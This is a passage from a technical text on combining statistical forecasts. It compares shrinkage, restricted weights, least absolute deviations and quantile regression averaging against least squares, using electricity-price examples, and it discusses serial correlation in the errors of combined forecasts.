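A restriction is an extreme form of prior opinion, since it gives no chance at all to weights outside the permitted set. Shrinkage is a milder form. It pulls the estimated weights part of the way towards a chosen target, usually equal weights. Ridge regression does this by adding a penalty to the sum of squared errors, so that the forecaster minimises S(w) + κΣ(wᵢ − 1/n)². The solution is

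w = (F′F + κI)⁻¹(F′y + (κ/n)1)

where I is the identity matrix and κ sets the strength of the pull. With κ = 0 this is Method A, and as κ grows the weights approach 1/n. As the record lengthens, F′F grows while κ stays the same, so the data gradually take over from the target.

The lasso penalises the absolute size of each weight's deviation from its target instead of the square, so it can set some deviations to exactly zero. When the target is equal weights, some forecasts get a weight of exactly 1/n and the rest get different weights. Wang and colleagues describe a two-step version by Diebold and Shin, who first use the lasso to drop some forecasts and then shrink the remaining weights towards equality.

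Clemen and Winkler (1986) shrank the covariance matrix instead of the weights. The forecaster starts with a guess at the matrix and decides how many observations that guess is worth. If the guess is worth twenty observations and the record has twenty quarters, the inverse of the guess and the inverse of the estimated matrix count equally. A guess with equal variances and equal correlations pulls the weights towards the simple average.

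The next table compares four strategies for choosing a single weight when the record is long. It shows how much each strategy raises the average squared error above V, in units of V/T, for different distances between the best weight and the restricted value.

| Distance in standard errors | Free estimate | Restriction | Restriction unless the F-test rejects it | Halfway between estimate and restriction |
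|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.26 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.44 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 1.95 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 1.21 | 4.25 |

The F-test protects the forecaster against a badly wrong restriction, but it does poorly when the restriction is off by two standard errors, since it still keeps the restriction about half the time. Shrinking halfway to the restriction does better at small distances and worse at large ones. The right amount of shrinkage would always improve on the free estimate, but that amount depends on the unknown distance, and choosing κ from past performance adds one more number to estimate.

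### The objection about bias

Granger and Ramanathan objected mainly that restricted weights leave the bias of the individual forecasts uncorrected. Theory strongly supports their position. Troschke and Trenkler note in *Linear Plus Quadratic Approach to the Mean Square Error Optimal Combination* that a weighted sum with a constant has the lowest possible MSE if the forecasts and the outcome are jointly normal. However, that result holds for the optimal weights and constant, which a forecaster can only estimate.

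A regression can restrict the weights to sum to one and still include a constant, a combination that is not among Granger and Ramanathan's three methods. The constant corrects for bias without putting any weight on the historical mean, but it is one more coefficient to estimate. The same correction works for equal weights, by adding the simple average's mean error to each new forecast.

On the hog-price data, the simple average was $1.26 too high over the first sixteen quarters. Correcting this bias would have cut its MSE for that period from 11.9 to 10.3, which is lower than Method B's. In the following eight quarters the simple average had almost no bias, and the same correction would have raised its MSE from 31.0 to about 32.4.

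Holden and Peel (1986), in *An empirical investigation of combinations of economic forecasts*, defended restrictions on similar grounds. They argued that econometric forecasts are unbiased beforehand, although they may look biased afterwards, and that combinations that use this fact are more efficient. Restricted weights did better than free ones with three econometric forecasts of British growth and inflation.

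If the weights must have a fixed sum, they can't stretch or shrink the combined forecast, and doing so helped in the example of the two forecasters who each hedged towards the mean temperature. But free weights have to be estimated, and in that example Method C beats the simple average only when the record is longer than forty days.

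## The case for least absolute deviations

Restricting the weights limits the harm that a few unusual periods can do, because the forecaster partly determines the weights before looking at the data. LAD can leave the weights as unrestricted as OLS does, but it changes how much each past error counts in choosing them.

The criterion is older than least squares. Roger Boscovich proposed it in 1757, but the calculations were awkward by hand, and few people used it before computers. Forecasters began using it to combine forecasts much later. Wang and colleagues give an example from 2014. In *An empirical comparison of alternative schemes for combining electricity spot price forecasts*, Nowotarski, Raviv and colleagues judged OLS weights unsuitable for day-ahead electricity prices and tried minimizing absolute errors in the same regression. Electricity is hard to store and supply has to match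 demand at every moment, so the price sometimes jumps to many times its usual level for a few hours.

### What one price spike does to the weights

Suppose that two models forecast tomorrow's electricity price, in dollars per megawatt-hour, and that their weights must sum to one. Only w, the weight on forecast 1, is left to choose. For each past day, let d be the gap between the forecasts, f₁ − f₂, and let r be the ratio (y − f₂)/d. The ratio is the weight that would have made that day's combined forecast exactly right. With any other weight, the error is

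e = d(r − w)

OLS minimises Σd²(r − w)² and LAD minimises Σ|d||r − w|. The solutions are

OLS: w = Σd²r / Σd², the mean of the ratios, weighted by d²

LAD: w = the median of the ratios, weighted by |d|

The LAD weight is the weighted median of the daily ratios. With the days sorted from lowest ratio to highest, it is the ratio of the first day at which the running sum of absolute gaps passes half the total.

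On each of four ordinary days, forecast 1 is 42 and forecast 2 is 40, so the gap is 2. The price is 41.00, 41.20, 41.40 and 41.60 on the four days, which gives ratios of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The OLS weight is their mean, 0.65. Any weight from 0.6 to 0.7 is a LAD solution, since the absolute errors add up to 0.80, their minimum, throughout that range.

On the fifth day the forecasts are again 42 and 40, but the price jumps to 51. The price is 11 above forecast 2 and the forecasts differ by 2, so the ratio is 5.5. OLS now gives forecast 1 a weight of 1.62, and LAD gives it 0.70. If the forecasts on the sixth day are again 42 and 40, the OLS weights give a combined forecast of 43.24, which is above both forecasts and well above the prices on the first four days. The LAD weights give 41.40.

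The spike could just as easily have pushed the OLS weight the other way. Suppose forecast 1 had been 2 dollars below forecast 2 that day, and the price had again ended 11 dollars above forecast 2. The ratio would have been −5.5, and OLS would have given forecast 1 a weight of −0.58, while LAD would have given it 0.60. The OLS weight on forecast 1 is therefore far too high or far too low depending on which forecast happened to be higher on one day when both were badly wrong.

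The OLS weight makes the derivative of its sum zero, so Σd·e = 0. The LAD weight brings the corresponding quantity, Σd·sign(e), as close to zero as it can, where sign(e) is 1 for a positive error and −1 for a negative one. Each day pulls on the OLS weight in proportion to its gap times its error, but on the LAD weight in proportion to its gap alone. At the old weight of 0.65, the OLS pulls are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 on the four ordinary days and 19.4 on the spike day. Under LAD, every day's pull has size 2. A price of 100 on the spike day would raise the OLS weight to 6.52 and leave the LAD weight at 0.70.

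The same holds with more forecasts and a constant. OLS chooses weights so that the products of each forecast and the errors sum to zero, and LAD does roughly the same with the signs of the errors. An unusual outcome can make an error arbitrarily large, but the error's sign is still 1 or −1.

### When a forecast itself misfires

Researchers who recommend LAD for combining forecasts usually have a different case in mind, in which a model does well in general but badly on certain dates. Nowotarski and Weron (2013), in *Computing electricity spot price prediction intervals using quantile regression and forecast averaging*, argue that squared error penalizes such a model more for those dates than absolute error does, and cuts its weight by more. Weiss and colleagues make the same argument, which also appears in *Forecast combinations in R using the ForecastCombinations package*, the manual for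 an earlier R package by one of them, Raviv.

The example shows this if we replace the spike day with a day on which forecast 1 is far off. Forecast 2 is 40 and the price is 41, much as usual, but forecast 1 is 46. The gap is 6 and the ratio is 1/6. On the four ordinary days, forecast 1 was never further from the price than forecast 2 and was usually closer. OLS still cuts forecast 1's weight from 0.65 to 0.32, while LAD cuts it only to 0.50.

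The argument fails if the misfire is large enough. In the table, the price stays at 41 and forecast 2 stays at 40, and only forecast 1 changes.

| Forecast 1 on the fifth day | Gap | Ratio | OLS weight | LAD weight | Share of that day in the weighted mean (OLS) | Share in the weighted median (LAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 20% | 20% |
| 46 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 69% | 43% |
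| 50 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 86% | 56% |
| 60 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 96% | 71% |

When forecast 1 is 60, LAD gives it even less weight than OLS does. An observation's leverage is the pull it has on a regression because its forecasts are unusual, and here it comes from the gap. LAD resists odd outcomes because it limits the effect of the error, but extreme forecasts can still distort the fit through the gap. If one day's gap is more than half of the total, which in this example means a gap of more than 8, LAD fits that day exactly.

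A longer record helps LAD much more than OLS. With sixty ordinary days, fifteen for each of the four ratios, and one misfire with a gap of 20, the LAD weight is 0.60. The OLS weight is only 0.28, because the misfire's squared gap of 400 exceeds the ordinary days' total of 240. A single misfire would need a gap of more than 120 to determine the LAD weight by itself. LAD is therefore most vulnerable to a misfire in short records, and where the individual forecasts usually agree closely but occasionally differ widely.

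Restrictions protect against different mistakes than LAD does. After the price spike, CLS would cap the weight on forecast 1 at 1, but LAD's 0.70 is closer to what the ordinary days suggest. After the misfire with a gap of 6, the OLS weight of 0.32 is already between zero and one, so CLS leaves it unchanged.

### Computing the weights

With more than two forecasts, or with a constant, the weighted median no longer gives the answer, and a computer has to search for it. The usual way is linear programming, which minimises a sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. An absolute value is not linear, but the forecaster can split each error into two parts that are: pₜ, the amount by which the combined forecast was too low, and nₜ, the amount by which it was too high. The problem is then to

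minimise Σ(pₜ + nₜ)

subject to yₜ = a + w₁f₁ₜ + w₂f₂ₜ + … + pₜ − nₜ, with pₜ ≥ 0 and nₜ ≥ 0

These conditions allow pₜ and nₜ to both be positive, but the minimisation rules this out, because subtracting the same amount from both would leave the equation true and make the sum smaller. At the solution, pₜ + nₜ is therefore the absolute error.

Linear programs have their solutions at corners, and for LAD a corner is a set of weights that fits some past periods exactly. With a constant and three forecasts there are four coefficients, so at least one best solution fits four past outcomes exactly. The example had only one coefficient, and after the spike the weight of 0.70 fit the third day exactly. LAD rarely fits an outlying outcome exactly, which is another way to see why it resists spikes.

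Corners also have drawbacks. The best weights may not be unique, as on the four ordinary days, and software then returns one set from the range. A small change in the data can also move the solution from one corner to another. In the misfire example, the LAD weight is 0.50 when the gap is a little under 8 and about 0.12 when it is a little over 8. The OLS weight declines smoothly over the same range.

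All the restrictions above are linear, so a forecaster can add them to the linear program. LAD can have a constant or not, and its weights can be required to sum to one, be nonnegative, or both. Weiss and colleagues define LAD with free weights and a constant, like Method C, while Nowotarski and Weron use free weights without a constant, like Method A. *Optimal Forecast Combination with Mean Absolute Error Loss* (Chan and Pauwels, 2023) requires the weights to sum to one, as in Method B, but allows negative weights.

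LAD is also a special case of quantile regression, which Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, introduced. The q-quantile of a quantity is the value that it stays below with probability q, so the median is the 0.5-quantile. Quantile regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ q|eₜ| over the periods with eₜ ≥ 0, plus Σ (1 − q)|eₜ| over the periods with eₜ < 0

We can see why this finds a quantile in a regression with only a constant. If we raise the constant slightly, the loss falls at a rate of q for each outcome above it and rises at a rate of 1 − q for each outcome below it. The two effects balance when a share q of the outcomes lies below the constant. With q = 0.5, the loss is half the sum of absolute errors, so minimising it is the same as minimising the sum itself. Forecasters can therefore use any quantile regression program to find LAD weights, and Raviv's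 package relies on the R package quantreg.

LAD is also called L1 regression in energy forecasting. The blog post *robust regression models for load forecasting* (2018) describes a test of three robust regressions for forecasting electricity demand from bad input data. All three performed better than four standard models, and L1 regression did best. The test covered single models, not combined forecasts.

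### The price of robustness

After four ordinary days and no spike, OLS used the size of every error to set the weight, whereas LAD used little more than the order of the ratios and so discarded information. Whether that matters depends on how often large errors occur.

For a long record, with errors that are independent and have the same distribution every period, the variances of the estimated coefficients are approximately

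OLS: σ²(F′F)⁻¹

LAD: (F′F)⁻¹ / (4h²)

where σ² is the variance of the errors, h is the height of their probability density at the median, and F is the matrix of past forecasts, with a column of ones added if there is a constant. LAD is accurate when h is large, which means that many errors are close to the median, and it does not matter how far away the rest are. OLS depends on the variance, to which a few huge errors can contribute most.

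Both formulas contain the same matrix, so the efficiency of LAD relative to OLS is the ratio of σ² to 1/(4h²), which is 4h²σ². An efficiency of 0.5 means LAD needs twice as many periods as OLS to estimate the weights equally well.

| Distribution of the errors | σ² (OLS) | 1/(4h²) (LAD) | Efficiency of LAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with a variance of 1 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 0.64 |
| The same, but one error in ten comes from a normal distribution three times as wide | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
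| The same, but one error in ten comes from a normal distribution five times as wide | 3.40 | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| t distribution with three degrees of freedom | 3.00 | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Double exponential, with λ = 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With normal errors, the efficiency of LAD relative to OLS is exactly 2/π, and *Robustness in sparse linear models* (2015) finds about the same value numerically. LAD therefore needs 157 days of data to match the precision of OLS with 100. The double-exponential distribution, also called the Laplace distribution, has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives its density as (λ/2)exp(−λ|c|) and its variance as 2/λ². Its height at the median, h, is therefore λ/2, so 1/(4h²) is 1/λ². This is half the variance, so LAD is twice as efficient as OLS under this distribution.

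The second row is the most useful in practice. When a tenth of the errors are three times as large as usual, the record already has visible outliers, yet the two methods are equally good. LAD becomes the better method when the outliers are larger or more common than that.

Simulations by Chan and Pauwels are consistent with this. They drew errors for five forecasts from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, 5,000 times for each record length from 20 periods to 1,000, and estimated the weights by both methods. On average the two sets of weights were nearly the same, but in short records the OLS weights varied more from sample to sample.

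The loss of efficiency under LAD adds to the error from estimating weights. With normal errors, each coefficient raises the average squared error by about 1.57V/T under LAD, compared with V/T under OLS. Fitting a constant and four weights to forty quarters raises it by about 12% with OLS and 20% with LAD. The simple average avoids this increase because it has no estimated weights, so it is harder to beat with LAD than with OLS.

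High correlation among the individual forecasts makes both OLS and LAD weights unstable, because it makes some elements of (F′F)⁻¹ large and that matrix appears in both formulas. The common recommendation to prefer LAD in this case therefore looks doubtful. Weiss and colleagues, for example, suggest it because OLS weights can be unstable. In the two-forecast example the matrix is 1/Σd², so if the models nearly always agree, the gaps are small and the OLS and LAD weights become unreliable at the same rate. With normal errors the variance of LAD weights is 57% larger than that of OLS weights, however strong the correlation. LAD gives more stable weights than OLS for correlated forecasts only if the errors also have heavy tails.

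Some methods fall between least squares and LAD. Bassett and Koenker suggested estimators built on regression quantiles that are about as efficient as least squares when the errors are normal. The Huber loss squares errors up to a threshold and penalizes larger ones linearly. With a threshold of one dollar, it gives forecast 1 a weight of 0.78 after the price spike, compared with 0.70 for LAD and 1.62 for OLS. Like LAD, it limits the influence of large errors but is vulnerable when the forecast itself is extreme.

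### The median as a target

OLS and LAD also differ in what they estimate. The mean of a set of outcomes minimises the average squared distance to them, and the median minimises the average absolute distance. In the same way, a combining regression fitted by OLS estimates the mean of the outcome given the forecasts, and one fitted by LAD estimates the median. The mean and median are the same for a symmetric distribution, but electricity prices are skewed because they spike upward much further than they fall.

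Suppose the price is 40 on nineteen days out of twenty and spikes to 240 on the other, and nobody can predict the spikes. One model always forecasts the mean, 50, and the other always forecasts the median, 40. With d = 10, the ratio is 0 on ordinary days and 20 on spike days. Its mean is 1 and its median is 0, so over a long record OLS puts all the weight on the first model and LAD puts all of it on the second.

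| Combined forecast | MAE | MSE | Forecast cost of one megawatt-hour a day for twenty days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (OLS) | 19 | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| 40 (LAD) | 10 | 2,000 | 800 |

The actual cost of those twenty days is $1,000 on average. LAD is nearly twice as accurate by the MAE and slightly worse by the MSE, but a buyer who used it to plan a budget would set the budget 20% too low. Anyone who scores combined forecasts by the MSE, or adds them up over time, needs forecasts of the mean, so LAD weights are at a disadvantage even if they are well estimated.

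The effect is milder when the data are skewed but have no spikes. For an exponential distribution, *Linear Model and Extensions* gives a mean of 1/λ and a median of (log 2)/λ, so the median is 31% below the mean. Forecasting the median instead of the mean lowers the MAE by 6% and raises the MSE by 9%.

If the regression includes a constant and the errors have the same distribution whatever the forecasts are, the best weights for the mean and the median are the same and only the constant differs. A forecaster who wants the mean can then estimate the weights by LAD and add the average past error to the combined forecast, although that average is sensitive to spikes. If the errors become more spread out as the forecasts rise, as they tend to do for prices, the best weights differ too.

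Chan and Pauwels go further and argue that, as long as the weights sum to one, the best weights for the MAE and the MSE are identical in large samples for almost any distribution of the errors, skewed or not. The claim is right for normal errors, because their average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times their standard deviation, so the same weights minimise both. It also fits the result Clements reports for elliptical distributions. The example with 240-dollar spikes contradicts it, but someone could object that the second model in that example is biased.

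The weights that minimize the MSE can differ from those that minimize the MAE even when the forecasts are unbiased and their errors are symmetric. Suppose forecast 1 misses by one dollar every day, while forecast 2 is exactly right on 99 days in 100 and misses by ten dollars on the other. Each miss is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the other forecast. Both forecasts have an error variance of 1, so the MSE is lowest with weights of a half each, which give an MSE of 0.5 and an MAE of 0.545. The MAE is lowest with all the weight on forecast 2, which gives an MAE of 0.10 and an MSE of 1. These figures would hardly change if forecast 2 usually missed by a few cents instead of being exactly right.

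Chan and Pauwels could not have found such a case in their simulations, because their t distribution has the elliptical symmetry that makes the two sets of weights coincide. It also gives every forecast equally heavy tails, whereas here only forecast 2 has rare, large errors.

Forecast 2 is also the purest example of a model that is usually good but sometimes far off. LAD puts all the weight on it even with unlimited data. Whether the forecaster should do the same depends, as Raviv points out, on how much harm a large miss does. If a ten-dollar error does as much harm as ten one-dollar errors, the LAD weights are right. If it does a hundred times the harm of a one-dollar error, as under squared error, putting all the weight on forecast 2 doubles the expected loss.

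### Quantile regression averaging

Some decisions need a quantile other than the median. Suppose a utility loses three times as much for each unit of demand it underestimates as for each unit it overestimates. It minimizes its expected loss by planning for the 0.75-quantile of demand, because the quantile regression criterion with q = 0.75 gives positive errors three times the weight of negative ones. *Optimal Forecast Combination Under General Loss Functions and Forecast Error Distributions* shows that skewed errors and asymmetric loss like this can change the best weights significantly, and can even overturn the usual finding that equal weights beat estimated ones.

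Other decisions need a range. For example, a power company that bids with a safety margin wants to know how high the price might go. Nowotarski and Weron proposed getting this range from the individual models' ordinary forecasts by running the combining regression as a quantile regression at several values of q, a method now called quantile regression averaging. For a 90% interval, the forecaster fits the regression once with q = 0.05 and once with q = 0.95, then puts the new forecasts into both equations to get the two ends of the interval. Each end has its own weights, and with q = 0.5 the method is LAD.

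In the two-forecast example, where the forecasts differed by 2 every day, the weight for any q is the q-quantile of the ratios. After the spike the ratios are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 5.5. The weight is 0.5 for q = 0.1 and 5.5 for q = 0.9, so on a day with forecasts of 42 and 40 the 80% interval runs from 41 to 51. The spike that LAD ignored now sets the upper end. An interval is meant to reflect such spikes, although five days are far too few to estimate one.

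The example also shows two faults. If forecast 1 is 38 instead of 42, the lower end is 39 and the upper end is 29, so the ends cross. This can happen because the two regressions are fitted separately. And if the models give the same forecast, the interval shrinks to a single point. Adding a constant to each regression removes the second fault and makes the first less common.

Nowotarski and Weron tested the method on hourly day-ahead prices for a utility in New Jersey. They used twelve models, treated each hour of the day as a separate series, and checked the intervals on 114 days from September 2011 to January 2012. For comparison, they built intervals around four other forecasts, using the quantiles of each forecast's past errors. These forecasts were an autoregression with temperature as an extra predictor, a version of it that does not assume normal errors, the simple average of the twelve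 models, and the LAD combination of the twelve models. An accurate 50% interval should contain half of the actual prices, and an accurate 90% interval should contain 90% of them.

| Method | Prices inside the 50% interval | Prices inside the 90% interval | Median width, 50% interval ($) | Median width, 90% interval ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 69.7% | 96.1% | 8.66 | 21.34 |
| Autoregression without the normal assumption | 56.5% | 94.2% | 5.94 | 20.64 |
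| Simple average | 58.6% | 94.4% | 5.89 | 23.22 |
| LAD | 56.4% | 93.6% | 5.79 | 21.87 |
| Quantile regression averaging | 53.6% | 92.1% | 5.62 | 19.51 |

Quantile regression averaging came closest to both targets, and its intervals had the smallest median width. All five methods covered too many prices, which the authors suggest may be because the test period was calmer than the months before it. They also tested whether each interval covered the right share of prices and whether its misses bunched together on neighbouring days. At the 1% level, the test rejected the quantile regression averaging intervals only for two peak hours. LAD with ordinary error quantiles did about as well on these tests as the simple average. The gain therefore came from letting the weights differ between the two ends of the interval, which a single set of LAD weights cannot do.

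The method has since become common in forecasting electricity demand. *Robust regression models for load forecasting* reports that quantile regression is heavily used there for probabilistic forecasts. However, it needs a long record. The first intervals in the New Jersey test used 224 past days for each hour. Only about eleven of those days lay below the 5% quantile, and the regression had to estimate twelve weights from them.

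## Serial correlation in the combined forecast's errors

The formulas for the precision of OLS and LAD weights assume that the errors of the combining regression are independent from one period to the next. In practice, a combined forecast that was too low last month is often too low again this month. Diebold's *Serial Correlation and the Combination of Forecasts* (1988) showed that free weights can cause this serial correlation even when no individual forecast's errors are serially correlated.

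### Correlated errors and correlated weights

Diebold's result is about serial correlation in the combined forecast's errors, not in the estimated weights. Weights re-estimated every quarter also resemble the previous quarter's, but for a different reason. If each estimate uses the latest sixty quarters, two successive estimates have fifty-nine quarters in common. The correlation between them is therefore about 59/60, even if the errors are independent and the best weights never change.

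*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) points out that when the errors are serially correlated, OLS weights are still right on average, but other estimates may be more precise. The usual standard errors are also wrong, because they are calculated as if the errors were uncorrelated across periods.

The size of the mistake depends on the forecasts too. Take two forecasts whose weights sum to one, and let r be the correlation between one period's combined error and the next. Let q be the same correlation for the gap between the forecasts. If both correlations die away geometrically over longer intervals, the variance of the OLS weight is the usual figure multiplied by

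(1 + qr) / (1 − qr)

With r = 0.5 and q = 0.8 the factor is 2.33, so forty quarters give only about as much information as seventeen quarters with independent errors. The F-test for restrictions would then reject too often. If the gap varies at random from quarter to quarter, q is zero and the usual standard error is correct.

Serial correlation affects LAD somewhat less, because the signs of the errors are less strongly correlated than the errors themselves. For normal errors with r = 0.5, successive signs have a correlation of one third, and the factor falls to 1.88. The efficiency of LAD relative to OLS rises from 0.64 for independent normal errors to 0.79.

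### Where the correlation comes from

Method C gives the historical mean ȳ the weight 1 − Σw, so we can split the outcome in the same proportions, as w₁yₜ + w₂yₜ + … + (1 − Σw)yₜ. Subtracting the combined forecast then gives its error, where b₁ and b₂ are the forecasts' average past errors:

combined error = w₁(e₁ₜ − b₁) + w₂(e₂ₜ − b₂) + … + (1 − Σw)(yₜ − ȳ)

For unbiased forecasts, the b terms are zero and the expression reduces to Diebold's decomposition, in which the combined error is the weighted sum of the individual errors plus a fraction of the outcome's distance from its mean.

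Suppose the weights on several temperature forecasts sum to 0.9. On a day 10 degrees hotter than average, the missing 0.1 of weight adds a degree to the error. Hot days tend to follow hot days, so the combined forecast is likely to be about a degree too low throughout a heatwave. The combined error is therefore partly predictable, even if the individual forecasts' errors are pure chance.

Zou and colleagues give the version for Method A, in which the whole outcome takes the place of its distance from the mean.

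The decomposition holds for any choice of weights, so LAD does not remove the serial correlation. LAD usually gives a different constant from OLS, but changing the constant shifts every error by the same amount and leaves the correlation between them unchanged. LAD limits the influence of large errors, whereas the serial correlation here comes from many small errors in the same direction.

If the weights sum to one, the last term is zero whatever the outcome. This is another argument for the sum-to-one rule, besides those about bias and estimation error. But the weighted sum of the individual errors remains, and the rule does not remove serial correlation from it.

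Sometimes the rule even causes serial correlation. Suppose that the outcome follows a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), in which each value is a fraction of the previous one plus a new random shock:

yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Let the shock uₜ have a variance of 1, and suppose that a cautious forecaster announces 0.72yₜ₋₁ instead of the best forecast, 0.9yₜ₋₁. With a weight of one, the error is 0.18yₜ₋₁ + uₜ. Successive errors have a correlation of 0.28, and the MSE is 1.17. A weight of 1.25 gives the best forecast, so the error is just the shock. Both parts of the decomposition are then partly predictable, but their predictable components cancel.

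### Diebold's example

Diebold illustrated the argument with simulated data from the same kind of series, with a coefficient of 0.9 and a shock variance of 1. Each of the two unbiased forecasts was the outcome plus random noise. For each of two data sets, Diebold estimated the weights on 80 observations and tested them on the next 20.

The two right-hand columns of the table give the average MSE expected over a very long test with the best possible coefficients. We assume that the noise is equally large in both forecasts and independent over time, and that the variance of the noise averaged across the two forecasts equals the MSE of the simple average in Diebold's test.

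| Method | MSE, first data set | MSE, second data set | Long-run MSE, first | Long-run MSE, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free weights, OLS | 5.71 | 2.98 | 2.02 | 1.24 |
| Weights summing to one, OLS | 3.38 | 1.69 | 3.27 | 1.63 |
| Simple average | 3.27 | 1.63 | 3.27 | 1.63 |
| Autoregressive errors | 1.56 | 1.45 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Both forecasts and the last outcome | – | – | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| The last outcome alone | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

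In the long run, free weights have a lower MSE than the sum-to-one rule, although in Diebold's figures the rule cut the MSE of free weights by more than 40% in both data sets. Serially correlated errors can be smaller than uncorrelated ones. In the first data set, the best free weights sum to about 0.62 and their errors have a serial correlation of 0.34, but their MSE is well below that of the sum-to-one rule.

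The test used a single draw of twenty periods for each case, and free weights did badly because of an unlucky draw. With weights summing to 0.62, an MSE of 5.71 requires the outcome to have been about five units from its mean for most of the test, more than twice its standard deviation of 2.3. An AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.9 can stay away from its mean for a long time, and free weights do badly when that happens. This is a real risk, but one draw is not enough to estimate how often it occurs.

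The forecasts themselves are also odd, because nobody who knew the last outcome would publish forecasts this poor. A forecaster who ignored both of them and multiplied the last outcome by 0.9 would have an average MSE of 1, lower than any figure in Diebold's test. Over only twenty periods, that forecaster's MSE would fall between 0.48 and 1.71 in 95% of samples, so the combination with autoregressive errors may have done at least as well in these data.

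Creating forecasts by adding noise to the outcome also guarantees the result that Diebold wanted to illustrate. Such forecasts vary more than the outcome, so the regression shrinks them and the weights sum to less than one. Careful forecasters produce forecasts that vary less than the outcome. If a single forecast makes the best use of its information, its ideal weight is exactly one, and the last term of the decomposition disappears without any restriction. The example proves that the problem can arise, but it probably exaggerates how serious the problem is for real forecasts.

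### Autoregressive errors and lagged outcomes

Diebold's remedy was to keep the combining regression and model its errors as a time series. In the simplest version, each error is a fraction γ of the previous one plus an unpredictable part ξ. Subtracting γ times last period's equation from this period's gives

yₜ − γyₜ₋₁ = a(1 − γ) + w₁(f₁ₜ − γf₁ₜ₋₁) + w₂(f₂ₜ − γf₂ₜ₋₁) + … + ξₜ

For any value of γ this is an ordinary regression with uncorrelated errors, so the forecaster can try many values and keep the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. This form of generalised least squares (GLS) estimates the weights more efficiently. It also improves the next forecast by adding γ times the last error to the weighted sum.

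LAD can use the same transformation, but a spike in period t then enters the transformed data twice, once in full and once multiplied by γ in the following period.

If we move γyₜ₋₁ to the right-hand side, the equation becomes a regression on the current forecasts and the previous period's outcome and forecasts, with restrictions linking the coefficients. Coulson and Robins (1993), in *Forecast combination in a dynamic setting*, dropped these restrictions and concluded that lagged outcomes improve the combined forecast but lagged forecasts do not. They also concluded that allowing for nonstationary data helps.

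Diebold's example is consistent with the first conclusion. In an AR(1) series, earlier values don't improve the forecast once the last outcome is known. In the first data set, the best regression gives a weight of 0.23 to the average of the two forecasts, 0.69 to the last outcome and zero to last period's forecasts. The model with autoregressive errors has to include last period's forecasts, and their noise raises the long-run MSE from 0.77 to 0.85.

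With real forecasts, the last outcome is often less useful because the forecasters already know it. On Barnard's airline data, Coulson and Robins's MSEs were 16.15 without lags and 16.18 with the lagged outcome, according to Liu and Vasnev. An error-correction regression, which explains the change in a series by how far its last value was from the expected level, had an MSE of 15.83, an improvement of 2%.

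Liu and Vasnev repeated the comparison on unemployment forecasts by six members of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. They re-estimated the weights every quarter and measured accuracy from 2006 to 2019.

| Method | MSE relative to the simple average |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.00 |
| Weights summing to one, OLS | 1.03 |
| Regression with the lagged outcome | 1.08 |
| Error-correction regression | 0.92 |
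| Weights summing to one, plus half of the last combined error | 0.59 |
| Weights and γ estimated together by GLS | 0.53 |
| Simple average, plus half of the last combined error | 0.51 |

Using the last error improves the combined forecast far more than switching between any of the sets of weights. Estimated weights did slightly worse than the uncorrected simple average without GLS and much better with it, but the same kind of correction improved the simple average just as much. Correcting each forecaster separately before averaging gave an MSE 21% above that of the simple average, probably because it requires many more estimates.

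### Adding back part of the last error

The last row of the table uses the simplest remedy, which needs no regression. Liu and Vasnev illustrate it with the two airline forecasts for 1953 that Bates and Granger used. The MSE was 196 for exponential smoothing, 188 for Box–Jenkins and 150 for their simple average. Although the average's weights sum to one, its successive errors had a correlation of about 0.54. Much of this came from exponential smoothing, whose successive errors had a correlation of 0.77. Adding half of the previous month's combined error to each combined forecast reduced the MSE to 103, a bigger gain than combining gave.

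Twelve months are a small sample, and the correction did not help in every one. In April it cut the error from 20 to 9.5, which accounts for more than half of the total gain. In May it changed the error from −3 to −13. Liu and Vasnev also chose the fraction after seeing the data.

A short calculation shows when the correction is worth making. If the errors average zero and successive errors have a correlation r, adding back a fraction γ of the last one multiplies the MSE by

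1 + γ² − 2γr

With γ = 0.5, the ratio of the MSE with the correction to the MSE without it is 1.25 − r. The correction therefore reduces the MSE only if r is above 0.25, and it raises the MSE by a quarter if the errors are independent. For the airline data, the formula gives a ratio of 0.71, and the actual ratio was 0.69.

The serial correlation can also change. In Liu and Vasnev's simulations, two forecasts had errors with strong serial correlation for sixty periods and weak serial correlation for the next sixty. In the second half, adding back half of the last error raised the MSE by 11%. Adding back a fraction estimated from past errors raised it by 21%, because the estimate still reflected the first sixty periods.

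Forecasters who use the sum-to-one rule face another kind of predictable error. *An Inconvenient Truth about Forecast Combinations* (Pincheira-Brown, Bentancor and Hardy, 2023) shows that, under mild assumptions, weighted averages of two forecasts are almost always inefficient, meaning that the error is correlated with the combined forecast. The two careful weather forecasters' average had this problem because it was too close to the mean on very hot and very cold days. Unrestricted least-squares weights with a constant remove this correlation, at least over the past record, but Diebold's example shows that they may make the errors correlated over time. A regression that also includes the last outcome can deal with both problems.

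### Forecasts several steps ahead

Some serial correlation is unavoidable. Suppose an economist forecasts output four quarters ahead and makes a new forecast every quarter. The error of a forecast made in March contains the surprises of the following four quarters, and the error of the next forecast, made in June, contains three of the same four. If the surprises are independent, equally large and simply add up, the correlation is 3/4 between successive errors, 1/2 between errors two quarters apart, 1/4 at three quarters and zero beyond that. The correlation arises even if every forecast is as good as it can be, and whatever the weights sum to.

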